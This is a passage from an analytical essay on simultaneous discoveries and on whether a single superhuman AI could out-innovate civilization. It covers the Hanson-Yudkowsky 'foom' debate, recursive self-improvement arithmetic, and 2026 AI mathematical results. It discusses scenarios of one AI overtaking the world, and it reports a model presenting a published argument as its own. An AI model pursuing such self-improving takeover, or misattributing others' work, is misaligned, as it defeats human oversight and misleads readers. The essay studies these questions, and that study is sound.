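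Displacing the same reference also doesn't always mean making the same discovery. It did for Alonzo Church and Alan Turing, who both built on Kurt Gödel's work and in 1936 independently showed that no mechanical procedure can decide, for every mathematical statement, whether it is provable. Li and colleagues' other example is Rosalind Franklin and Raymond Gosling, who they say proposed the double helix independently of Watson and Crick. Franklin was close to the answer, but Watson and Crick had seen her X-ray results, so the two discoveries weren't independent.

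Edward Lorenz's 1963 paper on chaos shows the problem with the method more clearly. Its most-cited reference is a 1916 paper on convection currents. Another paper could have displaced that reference by offering a better theory of convection, without having anything to do with chaos. Similarly, gas lamps and electric lamps both displaced candles, but they are different inventions.

Li and colleagues also found that highly disruptive papers were in the same field as their most-cited reference 62 percent of the time, compared with 1.5 percent if fields were matched at random. They take this as evidence that breakthroughs come mostly from focused work on a problem rather than from random recombination. But ordinary papers mostly cite their own fields too, so random matching is an easy benchmark to beat. The test also uses only one reference per paper, and the idea behind the breakthrough may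 have come from another.

### Finding papers with the same influence

*Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (Kim, Kojaku and Ahn, 2025) shows that the disruption index can hide true multiples. In November 1974, teams led by Burton Richter and Samuel Ting announced the same new particle, the J/ψ meson, and their papers cited each other. A paper's score drops when later papers cite it along with one of its references, so later papers that cited both announcements lowered one paper's score from 0.80 to −0.64. Peter Higgs's 1964 paper on how particles get their mass fell from 0.28 to −0.27 because it cited François Englert and Robert Brout, who had independently proposed the same mechanism. A cutoff of 0.2 would exclude all four papers.

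Kim and colleagues' alternative uses the whole network of citations. A computer program follows random chains of citations and uses them to calculate two vectors, or lists of numbers, for each paper. One represents the earlier work the paper builds on, and the other represents the later work that builds on it. The distance between a paper's two vectors measures how disruptive it was. If two papers have very similar vectors for later work, other scientists have used them in much the same way, which suggests they may contain the same discovery.

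Among 332,518 physics papers, this method produced 18,417 pairs published in the same year. Kim and colleagues checked 80 highly cited papers from these pairs by hand. Thirty-four acknowledged an independent discovery of the same thing, and 30 belonged to pairs in which the same authors had spread one discovery over two papers. The other 16 were not simultaneous discoveries. The method finds good candidates, but somebody still has to read the papers to confirm them. It also can't be used to estimate an overall rate, since nobody has checked the less-cited pairs or counted the independent discoveries it missed.

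### The rates compared

| Source | What counts as a multiple | Work included | Rate | What it implies about replaceability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lemley | Similar inventions at about the same time | Mostly famous inventions | "Almost all" | Famous inventors usually had rivals, but not always with an equally good version |
| Hagstrom | A scientist reports being scooped | Current projects in 1966 | About 2.5% per project | Few researchers had a rival just ahead of them |
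| Patent interferences | Two applicants claim the same invention | US patents | 0.02% | Very little, because most overlaps never reached this stage |
| Rejected patent applications | A patent blocks a later application | US patents, over ten years | At most about 8% | Some inventions would have had a second inventor, though some applicants may have copied |
| Hill and Stein | Teams finish the same or a very similar protein before either structure is public | Nearly all known structures | 2.9% scooped; 5% in a race | Most teams had no rival within a few months |
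| Hill and Stein, top journals | The same | Projects comparable to a *Science* paper | 8.1% scooped | Replacements are more common for important work |
| Painter and colleagues | Papers introduce the same term in one year | Terms that stayed in use | Up to 5.6% | Few people were bringing in the same idea at once |
| Li and colleagues | Disruptive papers displace the same reference | Highly cited papers | Not given | Others often replaced the same older work, perhaps with a different discovery |
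| Kim and colleagues | Authors acknowledge an independent discovery | 80 highly cited candidates chosen for similarity | 34 of 80 | Some leading physicists were replaceable, but the share is unknown |

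## The argument over a single superhuman AI, 2008 to 2026

Most scientists have no rival about to make the same discovery, so an AI that worked much faster than people could get well ahead of them. In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued on their shared blog about whether one AI could get ahead of everybody else combined. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects their posts. "Foom" was their word for an AI improving itself until, within weeks or even hours, it is far more capable than anything else.

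### Thousands of small insights

Hanson's main example was the engineer Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to build better tools, and then using those tools to build even better ones. Six years later his team gave a demonstration in San Francisco that included video conferencing, linked text like that of the web, and the first computer mouse the public had seen. Hanson thought that if a small team could ever outrun the world by improving its own tools, this one should have had a good chance. Instead it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson doubted that even a trip to the future to see modern software would have helped the team much, because a useful tool needs thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

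In 2010 Hanson compared minds to cities. Land around New York was worth trillions of dollars because people wanted to be near the other people there, though nobody really understood why the city worked so well. A good city depends on getting many details right, so nobody expects a genius to discover a theory of cities and build one that makes all the others obsolete. Hanson thought minds, too, improve mostly a little at a time.

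Hanson did expect very fast growth, perhaps a hundred times the current rate or more within the next century. A later post of his, quoted in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, has the world economy doubling every few months instead of every fifteen years. But he doubted that one project would leave the others behind, because he expected developers to share standards, trade knowledge and leak information. If a project found twenty great insights, each doubling the AI's effectiveness and so helping it find the next, the AI would become about a million times as effective (2^20). Hanson considered that nowhere near enough to take over the world.

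Hanson seems to have been right about how AI improves. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), estimates that the computing needed for a given level of performance has fallen by about two-thirds a year, mostly through many small changes. Hanson was less right about Cyc, a project to type common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand, which he defended and Yudkowsky dismissed. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later comparison of their predictions, sides with Yudkowsky on Cyc.

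Many small improvements could come from a single organization. Engelbart's team had too few people to make thousands of them. A company that could run a million AI researchers might make them all in-house and keep them secret.

### What the growth of the brain suggests

Yudkowsky thought Engelbart was the wrong comparison, because better tools had not changed the brains of Engelbart's team. People have improved their knowledge and methods throughout history without being able to redesign their brains. An AI that could rewrite its own program would be improving the system that makes the improvements.

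Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, said that the outcome depends on the returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much extra ability an AI gains by using its existing ability to improve itself. He illustrated this with a chain reaction in a pile of uranium, which grows if the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to, k, is above 1 and dies out if k is below 1. In the first man-made chain reaction, in 1942, k was 1.0006 and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. If some of the neutrons had not come out after a delay, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second with the same k, so the speed of the returns matters as well as their size.

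If k is below 1 for AI, millions of artificial John von Neumanns achieve little more than one would. If it is slightly above 1, AI speeds up the economy as a whole, which is roughly how Yudkowsky understood Hanson's position. If it is far above 1 and the returns come quickly, one AI can overtake everyone else.

Yudkowsky argued from human evolution that the returns to improving intelligence are high. Natural selection proceeds by small random changes without foresight, yet it doesn't seem to have taken ten times as long to make each further improvement in our ancestors' intelligence. Human brains are only about four times the size of chimpanzees', and they use about 20 percent of the body's energy. If our ancestors had gained little from extra thinking, their brains would have shrunk as they became more efficient, because less tissue could have done the same thinking. Their brains grew instead,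 so better organization must have made additional brain tissue more worthwhile.

Hanson explained human success differently. In *Debating Yudkowsky* (Overcoming Bias, 2011), he summarized his view that humans pulled away from chimpanzees because they could pass on what they learned through language, and that such culture brings little benefit until there is enough of it. Henrich's account of brain growth supports him. Henrich told Patel that extra brain tissue for learning from others is wasted when nobody else knows much, but becomes valuable as knowledge builds up. Larger brains may therefore have been useful because our ancestors had more to learn. Henrich added that human brains have shrunk over the last 10,000 years, when technology advanced most.

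This weakens Yudkowsky's evidence for high returns on individual intelligence. It does less to rule out a powerful AI, because an AI can learn from human culture too.

### Does intelligence belong to civilization?

François Chollet, who created the widely used deep learning library Keras, made an argument close to Henrich's in his 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. He wrote that most of our intelligence lies outside our brains, in books, tools and other people, and that "a smart human raised in the jungle is but a hairless ape." He saw no reason why a superhuman brain would gain exceptional power over the world, since people with exceptionally high IQs don't. He thought civilization as a whole might build an AI more intelligent than any person, but that this AI couldn't design its own successor alone any more than one person could. He also thought science had advanced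 at a steady pace despite ever better tools because each improvement runs into a limit elsewhere.

Yudkowsky answered Chollet passage by passage in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded. He argued that humans all have much the same brain, so the most successful human's achievements are weak evidence of what a very different mind could do, just as nobody could have predicted the moon landing from the achievements of the cleverest chimpanzee.

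He also gave two examples from games. One was AlphaGo Zero, which taught itself Go by playing against itself and in three days surpassed everything people had learned about the game. This refutes the general claim that one system can't outdo what a civilization has accumulated. But AlphaGo Zero had the exact rules of Go, so it could play a huge number of games with very little time or money spent on each. Nobody can test new drugs that way, but mathematical proofs are closer to Go because a computer can check them.

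Yudkowsky's other example was a chess game that the world champion Garry Kasparov won against thousands of people who coordinated online, led by four chess masters. He took this to show how badly human brains combine, since talking is a slow way to share thoughts. That may be so, but a chess team has to agree on one move at a time, while inventors can work on thousands of things at once.

Chollet's jungle example shows that a mind without culture achieves very little. By contrast, an AI trained on much of what people have written starts with a large part of civilization's knowledge, though without the hands-on skills nobody wrote down. To out-innovate civilization, it has to add to that knowledge faster than everybody else does, and it can keep reading what they publish.

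### Henrich and Patel on societies of AIs

In their interview, published in March 2025, Patel told Henrich that Henrich's work had made it seem less likely that a single superintelligence would be extremely powerful. Patel now expected the large effects to come from a society of AIs. Henrich agreed, saying that people credit individual brain power with what a network of minds has achieved by "gnawing away at problems over long periods of time".

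Patel thought a society of AIs would be far better than ours at the things Henrich considers important. People spend about twenty years learning before they contribute much, whereas anyone with the hardware can copy everything an AI knows. AIs could share their thoughts without putting them into words, and their population could grow as fast as people built computers. One AI could learn the equivalent of a doctorate in every field, with the cost of training spread over all its copies. An AI with the whole internet in mind at once might see us much as we see the isolated Tasmanians. Patel also pointed out that no company knows how to reproduce the culture of SpaceX. If its employees were AIs, somebody could make a thousand copies of the entire firm and assign each a different problem.

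Henrich found this interesting but worried that such a society might lack the copying mistakes and chance meetings behind many human innovations. Wars, pandemics, bad weather and economic crises keep forcing human societies to respond to something new, and he feared that a very uniform system of AIs would have too few such shocks. An exact copy of a successful organization might also fail ten years later, when conditions had changed.

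AI developers could probably deal with some of these problems. Patel observed that language models already make plenty of mistakes, and Henrich agreed that there might be a way to use them. Henrich also suggested running many different versions of an organization instead of one, though he said he had no strong opinions about any of this. It is easy to add random errors to a program but harder to give its copies different experience, and copies that learned from the same text may all overlook the same possibilities.

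Patel then challenged the whole theory by pointing out that ants have farming, livestock and division of labor, but that no amount of collective learning will get them to the moon. Henrich replied that most human societies never got there either, and that the one that did had first developed better standards of evidence. But when Patel said the same of chimpanzees, Henrich accepted that they would need genetic changes as well as cultural ones. Connecting minds therefore helps only as far as those minds can use what they learn. A network of abler minds might make discoveries that no human network could. This is an argument for societies of AIs, but it also means that one very able mind has an advantage that the number of minds in a network doesn't measure.

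### Two papers from Google

In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) call the idea that the future belongs to a single giant mind "almost certainly wrong". They argue that earlier leaps in intelligence came from new ways of joining minds together, such as language, writing and bureaucracy. A Sumerian scribe could keep grain accounts without understanding what the system did for the whole economy. They expect the next leap to come from eight billion people working with hundreds of billions of AI agents. Like Hanson, they compare its growth to that of a city.

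Evans and colleagues' new evidence comes from reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. They report that these models simulate arguments between different points of view, and that encouraging the debates makes the answers more accurate. Training that rewards only correct answers also makes the debates more common. This is good evidence that debate helps with reasoning, but each debate took place inside a single model. If one model can hold a useful debate with itself, the distinction between a single mind and a society is less clear than their conclusion requires.

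Genewein and colleagues define superintelligence as a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem with the technology of 2010. The system should also be at least about ten times as fast. An AI that was cleverer than every individual expert but couldn't match the whole group would not qualify. Under this definition, a superintelligence must be able to out-innovate large organizations, but whether anyone will build one remains a separate question.

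The two papers disagree less than they seem to, because Genewein and colleagues allow a single superintelligence to consist of millions of copies. They differ more over who would be in charge. Evans and colleagues want people and AIs to check each other through institutions like courts and markets. Genewein and colleagues think AI groups might work well under central control, since an AI chief executive could talk to every employee.

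### One mind, one model or one owner

Much of this argument depends on what "single" means. Yudkowsky didn't think it mattered whether an AI was one agent or a hundred, as long as it behaved from the outside as if it had one set of goals. He also told Hanson in 2008 that even if no AI got far ahead of the others, together they could still leave humans behind.

| Meaning of "single" | Example | Main obstacle to out-innovating civilization |
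|---|---|---|
| One mind | One train of thought on one very fast computer | It must make up for the lack of numbers with speed or ability |
| One model in many copies | Millions of copies of the same program | The copies may all think alike |
| One owner | A company that runs many different models | It may depend on outsiders' data, tools and discoveries, and its own may leak |

Patel and Henrich's conclusion is most convincing when applied to a single mind. The evidence on collective brains gives little reason to doubt that one owner with enough AIs, and enough variety among them, could out-innovate everyone else. Hanson's objections about trade and leaks matter much more in that case.

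### How fast would one mind have to think?

A rough calculation shows how large a disadvantage one mind would have. Suppose N equally able people working in parallel produce N^λ times as much research as one of them, where λ is below 1 if they partly duplicate each other's work. One mind of the same ability that thinks s times as fast produces s times as much, so to match them it needs

s = N^λ

The world has just under ten million full-time researchers. The last column of the table assumes that the AI works all 168 hours in a week, while the people work 40.

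| λ | Speed needed to match ten million people | Speed needed if the AI never stops |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3,162 times | about 750 times |
| 0.75 | about 178,000 times | about 42,000 times |
| 1 | 10 million times | about 2.4 million times |

So heavy duplication of work among people makes it much easier for a single mind to compete with them. The calculation assumes that both sides start with the same knowledge, that neither has to wait for experiments, and that λ stays constant from one researcher to ten million.

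That last assumption is the least realistic, because a chemist and a historian hardly duplicate each other's work. Suppose the ten million people work on 10,000 separate problems, with a thousand people on each, and λ is 0.5 within each problem. Each group then does the work of about 32 people, so together the groups do the work of about 316,000. To match them, the lone mind has to think about 316,000 times as fast as a person, which is 100 times the speed in the top row of the table.

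The result changes if the AI can be copied. A million copies, each thinking ten times as fast as a person, produce 10 × 1,000,000^λ. With everyone working on a common pool of problems, that is 10,000 if λ is 0.5 and about 316,000 if λ is 0.75, more than the ten million people produce in either case. But if the copies' ideas are so similar that their λ is only 0.3, they produce about 630, while the people, with a λ of 0.5, produce 3,162. The sameness that worries Henrich could therefore decide the outcome even when the copies are fast and numerous.

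An abler mind would need less speed, and it might solve some problems that no number of ordinary researchers could.

### When better AI does more research

In semi-endogenous growth models, where ideas get harder to find, a one-time jump in the number of researchers produces a burst of progress that fades. AI could escape this if its own results kept adding to the research effort. To keep the growth rate constant, research effort has to rise by a factor of

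2^((1 − φ)/λ)

each time the technology doubles, where φ describes how existing knowledge affects new discovery. If every doubling brings more extra effort than this, growth accelerates. Jones's estimates of φ, which assume that λ is 1, give very different thresholds.

| Technology | φ | Research effort needed after each doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chips | 0.8 | 1.15 times as much |
| US economy as a whole | −2 | 8 times as much |
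| Corn and soybeans | −5 or −6 | 64 to 128 times as much |

Suppose that AIs do all the research on AI software, using a fixed stock of computers. When they make the software twice as efficient, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers. Research effort then doubles with each doubling of efficiency, which would be more than enough if software is like chips and far too little if it is like the whole economy. In the growth equation, L rises in proportion to A, so

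dA/dt = θ A^(λ + φ)

and growth accelerates if λ + φ is greater than 1. The next table starts from a tripling of efficiency per year, the rate that Genewein and colleagues use for recent years.

| λ + φ | First doubling takes | Tenth doubling takes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 8.1 months | 28 months |
| 1 | 7.6 months | 7.6 months |
| 1.2 | 7.1 months | 2 months |

With a sum of 1.2, the equation gives infinite efficiency after about four and a half years. That can't happen, so something would have to slow the growth before then. Even in this case, the early doublings take months, not the weeks or hours Yudkowsky had in mind. Doublings that fast would require a large jump in research effort at the start or a much higher sum.

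The first doubling takes nearly the same time in all three cases, so we might not be able to tell from early progress which case we are in. Genewein and colleagues similarly say that self-improving AI could bring explosive growth or taper off fairly soon, and that there is no historical precedent to fit a forecast to.

### Waiting for experiments

Faster thinking helps less when researchers have to wait for results. In his reply to Chollet, Yudkowsky imagined AI researchers who thought a thousand times as fast but whose computers ran at the usual speed. He guessed that their progress might be only 50 times as fast. He thought that computers a thousand times as fast would speed up today's researchers at most fivefold, so he believed that thinking limited progress more than computing speed did.

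If a fraction x of a project's time goes to experiments that can't be hurried, then thinking s times as fast speeds up the whole project by

1 / (x + (1 − x)/s)

| Share of time spent on experiments | Speedup from thinking 1,000 times as fast |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times |
| 10% | 9.9 times |
| 2% | 48 times |
| None | 1,000 times |

Yudkowsky's guess of 50 thus corresponds to experiments taking about 2 percent of the time. AI researchers disagree about whether a shortage of computing power slows them more than the time it takes to think of experiments, write the code and interpret the results.

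This limit is severe for one mind that runs one experiment at a time. To match ten million people if λ is 0.5, it has to speed up research 3,162 times. If experiments take more than about 0.03 percent of research time, it can't reach that speedup however fast it thinks. It would have to run thousands of experiments at once, which would require a large share of the world's laboratories and computers, and other people own those.

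In AI research, the AIs also use the same chips as their experiments, so running more copies leaves less computing power for experiments. With more efficient software, many experiments need less computing power, and researchers can choose smaller ones, but neither helps if an idea works only in very large systems.

The supply of computing is growing quickly for now. Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year hardware gives 1.5 times as much computing per dollar, spending on it grows 2.5-fold, and software becomes three times as efficient. The product, rounded down, is a tenfold yearly increase in effective compute, meaning computing power adjusted for better software. Ten more years at that rate would bring a ten-billionfold increase. Spending can't grow 2.5-fold a year for very long, but even if it stopped growing, the other two factors would multiply effective compute by about 4.5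 a year.

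## What discoveries made with AI show about recombination and independence

By late 2026, AI models had solved enough open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science to test some of these arguments. A discovery made by one model alone is evidence about what a single mind can do, and the same discovery made separately by two models is evidence about whether it was inevitable. Both kinds of evidence are harder to interpret than they look, because the models learn from much the same human writing.

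### One agent, one prompt

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released papers on 372 open problems. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) puts the cost of that computing very roughly at $100 to $1,000.

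OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. The old catalogues of multiples didn't record how many problems had been attempted, and OpenAI hadn't always done so either. When the company published ten results in August that cost under $2,000 each, the programmer Willison (2026) noted that it hadn't disclosed how many problems it had spent that much on without success.

The 372 results cover about 9 percent of the 4,000 problems. The model fully solved 63 percent of the 372 and settled special cases of another 27 percent, so it fully solved about 6 percent of the 4,000. If the failures cost as much as the successes, each result cost between $1,100 and $11,000 with the failures included.

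This is good evidence that a discovery doesn't always need many minds working on it at the time. A single copy of the model, working through the 4,000 problems one at a time at three hours each, would have finished in about 16 months. But the agent started with what generations of mathematicians had written. Mathematicians had also chosen the problems and stated them precisely, which was much of the work in Herbert Simon's lunchtime puzzle about Planck's formula.

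Some of the results also depended on each other. One paper shows that no algorithm can decide, for every equation of a certain kind, whether it has a solution in fractions. Its proof relies on two other new results from the same release. Another paper proves a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about how prime numbers are spaced, and four others in the release cite it. So some of the model's results were already being used to produce others, much as circuits in Arthur and Polak's simulation were built from earlier circuits.

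OpenAI worked very differently on the Navier–Stokes problem, a million-dollar prize question about the equations of fluid flow. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) quotes a *Scientific American* report that the solution took a swarm of 10,000 agents and cost millions of dollars in computing.

In another case, a team of AI agents made a discovery after a first attempt had failed. Anthropic describes how an employee who isn't a mathematician asked its model Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis. Claude tried 650 ideas, and none worked. Asked to try again, it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 subagents, which ran thousands of numerical checks and refereed one another's work. They found a new lower bound related to the hypothesis.

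Neither case shows how much the extra agents contributed. Claude's second attempt went much deeper than the first, and OpenAI used its swarm on one of the most famous problems in mathematics. A fair test would compare a team with a single agent given the same amount of computing.

Teams of AI agents can at least divide up a large job. Anthropic used one to translate the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The agents took a little under two weeks. They kept a searchable description of each intermediate theorem so they could reuse each other's work, and this led to a simpler proof. In Henrich's terms, they had many contacts and very high transmission fidelity. But mathematicians already knew how to prove the theorem, so the job tested coordination more than invention.

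### Old parts and a new code

Experts have traced ideas in some AI proofs to earlier papers. One of OpenAI's ten results from August concerns groups, which are collections of mathematical objects that combine according to fixed rules. Mathematicians had long wondered whether every group is "sofic", meaning that simpler groups can approximate it in a particular way. OpenAI's model Astra proved that at least one isn't. Howlett reports in *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* that the key step combined ideas from two papers, from 2016 and 2019.

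This is a very clear case of recombination. Yet a lack of contact can't explain why nobody had combined the two ideas before, because the mathematician Andreas Thom had coauthored both papers. Both ideas had been available to him, and to anybody who followed his work, for seven years. Thom called the result "creative and at the same time elementary". It seems that people either hadn't thought of joining the ideas or hadn't had the patience to see whether it would work.

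A second August result improved the known limit on how densely spheres can fill a space with very many dimensions. Its proof depends on an argument that Astra presented as its own, although Steven Miller and a collaborator had published it in 2016. Miller accused OpenAI of plagiarism, and the company later reworded its announcement. Like Wallis with his page-numbered tables, Astra may have absorbed the idea without keeping track of the source. It may also have worked the argument out from scratch, since the proof would look the same either way.

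OpenAI's October proof of the Unique Games Conjecture seems to contain something newer. The conjecture implies that for many optimization problems, no efficient method can do even slightly better than the standard approximation, unless a very large class of hard problems turns out to be easy. Proofs in this area often use a code, a way of writing information with so much redundancy that a few spot checks reveal errors. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked toward a proof for many years, wrote that the paper "invents a completely new bizarre code", in messages her husband published in *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026). The code was neither of the two she would have expected, and it was recursive, meaning that it was built from versions of itself.

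Moshkovitz sent those messages on the night of the release, when hardly anyone had understood the proof, and she also complained that it named earlier works without explaining why they applied. Still, few people are better placed to recognize a new code. Codes, recursion and spot checks are all old, and a defender of recombination could point to that, but Gutenberg's hand mold can be broken down in the same way. Nobody has traced the new code to specific earlier papers, whereas the key step in the sofic proof can be traced to two.

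In their notes, Leech and colleagues place the weaker Riemann result somewhere in between. The proof introduces a new sieve, a tool for filtering numbers, but the paper describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible.

The October results also provide rare evidence about discoveries that nobody had made, which Simonton could only estimate by extending a curve. Many people had tried these problems, some of them for decades, yet about one in eleven was solved, at least in part, with a few hours of computing. If many of the solutions resemble the sofic proof, mathematicians had left usable combinations untried for years, as one would expect if testing them is the bottleneck. But the list can't show how common such delays are, because it excludes problems that people solved promptly.

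### Two papers, three hours apart

Hall reports in *AI helped produce two proofs for the same cryptography problem* that two groups submitted proofs of the same result in quantum cryptography on the same Thursday in July 2026. The result concerns unclonable encryption, which uses quantum physics to stop an eavesdropper from splitting an encrypted message into two copies that can both be read once the key is known. Researchers set out the modern version of the problem in 2019, but their schemes were either inefficient or needed extra assumptions to be secure.

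Seyoon Ragavan, a doctoral student at MIT, had tried the problem a couple of years earlier and failed. In July he heard a speaker raise it again at the Simons Institute in Berkeley. He gave it to OpenAI's newly released GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, let it work in two-hour stretches, and redirected it when necessary. Amit Sahai of UCLA had also heard the question there that month. He and Prabhanjan Ananth of UC Santa Barbara used the same model inside a custom system that helps AI models propose and criticize solutions. The two papers were submitted three hours apart, and both credit the model with the core ideas.

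This is a multiple of grade two if we count the people involved, but if we count whoever had the central idea, it is closer to one discoverer answering the same question twice. It differs from the case of Darwin and Wallace, who both read Malthus but each worked out natural selection himself.

The case fits Ogburn's argument about timing very well. The problem had been open for seven years, and two solutions appeared almost at once after a new element arrived. The case also shows that the people were replaceable. Ananth told Hall that the first step now, when somebody mentions an open problem, is to see whether GPT can solve it. If researchers do this after a conference talk, everyone in the audience with a subscription could find the same solution and count as an "independent" discoverer.

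Duplicate discoveries made with one model therefore need a different interpretation. Suppose two runs each solve 372 of the same 4,000 problems. If their successes are unrelated, they will share about 35 solutions. If the model can solve exactly 372 and always does, they will share all 372. A large overlap would show how alike the runs are, but it would be very weak evidence about whether mathematicians without the model were close to the same results.

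Once a proof is public, shared models also make it easy to produce variants. OpenAI's October release included a proof that certain exceptional numbers, Landau–Siegel zeros, don't exist. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that mathematicians then competed to find the simplest version. Ben Green of Oxford found an elegant one in conversation with Astra and said that "no human originality is claimed". Three others used Astra and Anthropic's Opus 5.5 to refine it further, and one of them, the undergraduate Kevin Barreto, got it down to three pages. These proofs aren't multiples, since everyone knew of the first one. But they suggest that the person asking still matters. The shortness of Barreto's proof was a side effect of his looking for one that used more elementary tools.

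### Two companies on the same day

Rival companies with different models offer a better test. On October 26, as AFP's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026) reported, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that a model had disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis dates from 1999 and concerns puzzles with n on-off switches and a long list of conditions, each involving three of the switches. Trying every setting takes 2^n attempts, and the hypothesis was that no algorithm can do much better than this kind of growth. According to Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026), both models found a faster algorithm on October 16, and both papers give the same running time:

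2^O(n log log n / √(log n))

The exponent still rises with n, but a little more slowly than n itself, which is enough to refute the hypothesis.

Another case came on November 23, when Anthropic and OpenAI both announced proofs that VP ≠ VNP. The problem, an algebraic relative of P versus NP, asks whether some formulas are too complicated to compute with any reasonably small number of additions and multiplications. According to Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Anthropic proved that one such formula, for an n by n table of numbers, needs at least about e^(c(log n)^(4/3)) operations, where c is a constant, and OpenAI proved a slightly weaker bound with 5/4 in place of 4/3. Both bounds grow faster than any power of n. 张 (2026), in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*, adds that the proofs share some ideas but differ at key steps.

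| Problem | Time between the two announcements | What the discoverers shared | What differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclonable encryption | 3 hours | The model and the source of the question | How people directed the model |
| Exponential Time Hypothesis | Same day | Date of discovery and running time | The model |
| VP ≠ VNP | About 4 hours | Some ideas | The model, key steps and final bound |

The different bounds make it likely that neither company copied the other's proof of VP ≠ VNP. The matching running times are harder to interpret. The natural approach may lead to that formula, just as Adams and Le Verrier both arrived at the same patch of sky, or both models may have learned the same half-finished approach from the same papers.

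Publication dates are a poor guide to discovery dates. WATTBA's *Ook OpenAI publiceert mogelijk bewijs voor VP ≠ VNP* (2026) notes that OpenAI dates its result to November 6, seventeen days before it appeared. The company evidently already had the proof and posted it within hours of Anthropic's. Merton's scientists also hurried to publish when a rival appeared, but few of them could hold back a finished discovery and then release it that quickly.

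Rumors also make it harder to judge whether discoveries are independent. In late November Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, wrote that several reliable sources had convinced him the companies were holding back major results relevant to cryptography, though he didn't trust the details. The companies' own researchers presumably hear such rumors too. A rumor that a problem has been solved can help a lab even if it contains none of the proof, because it encourages the lab to keep trying. Suppose each attempt at a problem has a 2 percent chance of success. A lab that gives up after ten attempts has an 18 percent chance of solving it. If the lab hears that a rival has succeeded and makes 200 attempts, its chance rises to 98 percent. Galileo had the same advantage when he heard that a Dutch telescope worked.

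So although a published proof makes others stop, as in Brannigan and Wanner's model, a rumor of an unpublished one may make them try harder. No evidence has come out that rumors played a part in either of these cases.

Even with these doubts, the two companies look more replaceable than almost any discoverers in the older catalogues. If Anthropic had never existed, OpenAI would probably still have disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis at the same time. Both companies needed the published work of human researchers, and neither had a substitute for it.

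### Matching an unpublished answer

One way to make sure that a model hasn't read the answer to a problem is to choose a problem whose answer is unpublished. First Proof, a challenge from early 2026, consisted of ten research problems that experts had solved privately. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), which describes the company's attempts at all ten, says that at least a couple had been open for years before the experts solved them. The challenge was designed so that a correct proof would be an independent discovery. However, The Stack's *OpenAI teases a new model capable of real mathematics research* mentions human prompting that broke the rules, so people had helped the model.

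A similar, well-known case comes from biology. José Penadés and colleagues at Imperial College London had spent years working out how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria. These pieces can build a virus-like shell but not the tail it needs to enter a cell. The team found that the pieces take tails from various viruses, each suited to different bacteria. Before publishing, Penadés asked Google's AI co-scientist, a system in which several AI agents propose, criticize and rank hypotheses, the same question. Within two days it had listed the same explanation first.

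The match is impressive, but the team had published a paper in 2023 showing that these pieces of DNA can take tails from viruses. The co-scientist had to add that tails from different viruses would let the DNA into different species. That was a short step, though it had taken people much longer. The team and the co-scientist therefore had a source in common, the team's own paper.

A cleaner test would use a model trained only on text from before a discovery. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has suggested training one on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it finds general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. General relativity is one of the best candidates for a discovery only one person could have made. Researchers at the University of Zurich have trained small models on text from before 1913 and several later dates. Much less text survives from those years than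 today's leading models are trained on, so such a model might fail only because it was trained on too little text. Success would be far more informative, provided that no later text had slipped into the training data.

### How alike are their ideas?

A million AI researchers would be worth much less if they all had the same ideas, as Henrich feared. In 2024 Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto had a language model generate 4,000 research ideas on a topic, and only about 200 remained after they removed near-duplicates. Yet expert reviewers had rated the model's ideas as more novel, on average, than those of human researchers, so ideas can seem original individually even when most of the set is repetition.

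If a list of 4,000 ideas contains 200 distinct ones, λ is about 0.64 over the range from one idea to 4,000. λ would be lower for longer lists, because new ideas were getting rarer as the list grew.

Using several models helps less than one might hope. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Liwei Jiang and colleagues gave open-ended requests to more than 70 models and found that the models often gave very similar answers. When they asked for a metaphor about time, most answers compared it to a river or a weaver. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues found that when two models both got a question wrong on one set of tests, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. The more accurate models had more mistakes in common, even when they came from different companies.

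The sameness can spread to what people write. Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser (2024) let some writers of very short stories see ideas from a language model. Readers judged those stories more creative, but the stories were more like one another. As in Derex and Boyd's game, everybody was copying the same good source.

These studies used older models and mostly small tasks, and may overstate the problem for research. The two proofs of VP ≠ VNP differed at key steps. But one proof came from each of two companies, and nobody knows how many different routes a thousand copies of one model would find.

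### Groups of models, and people among them

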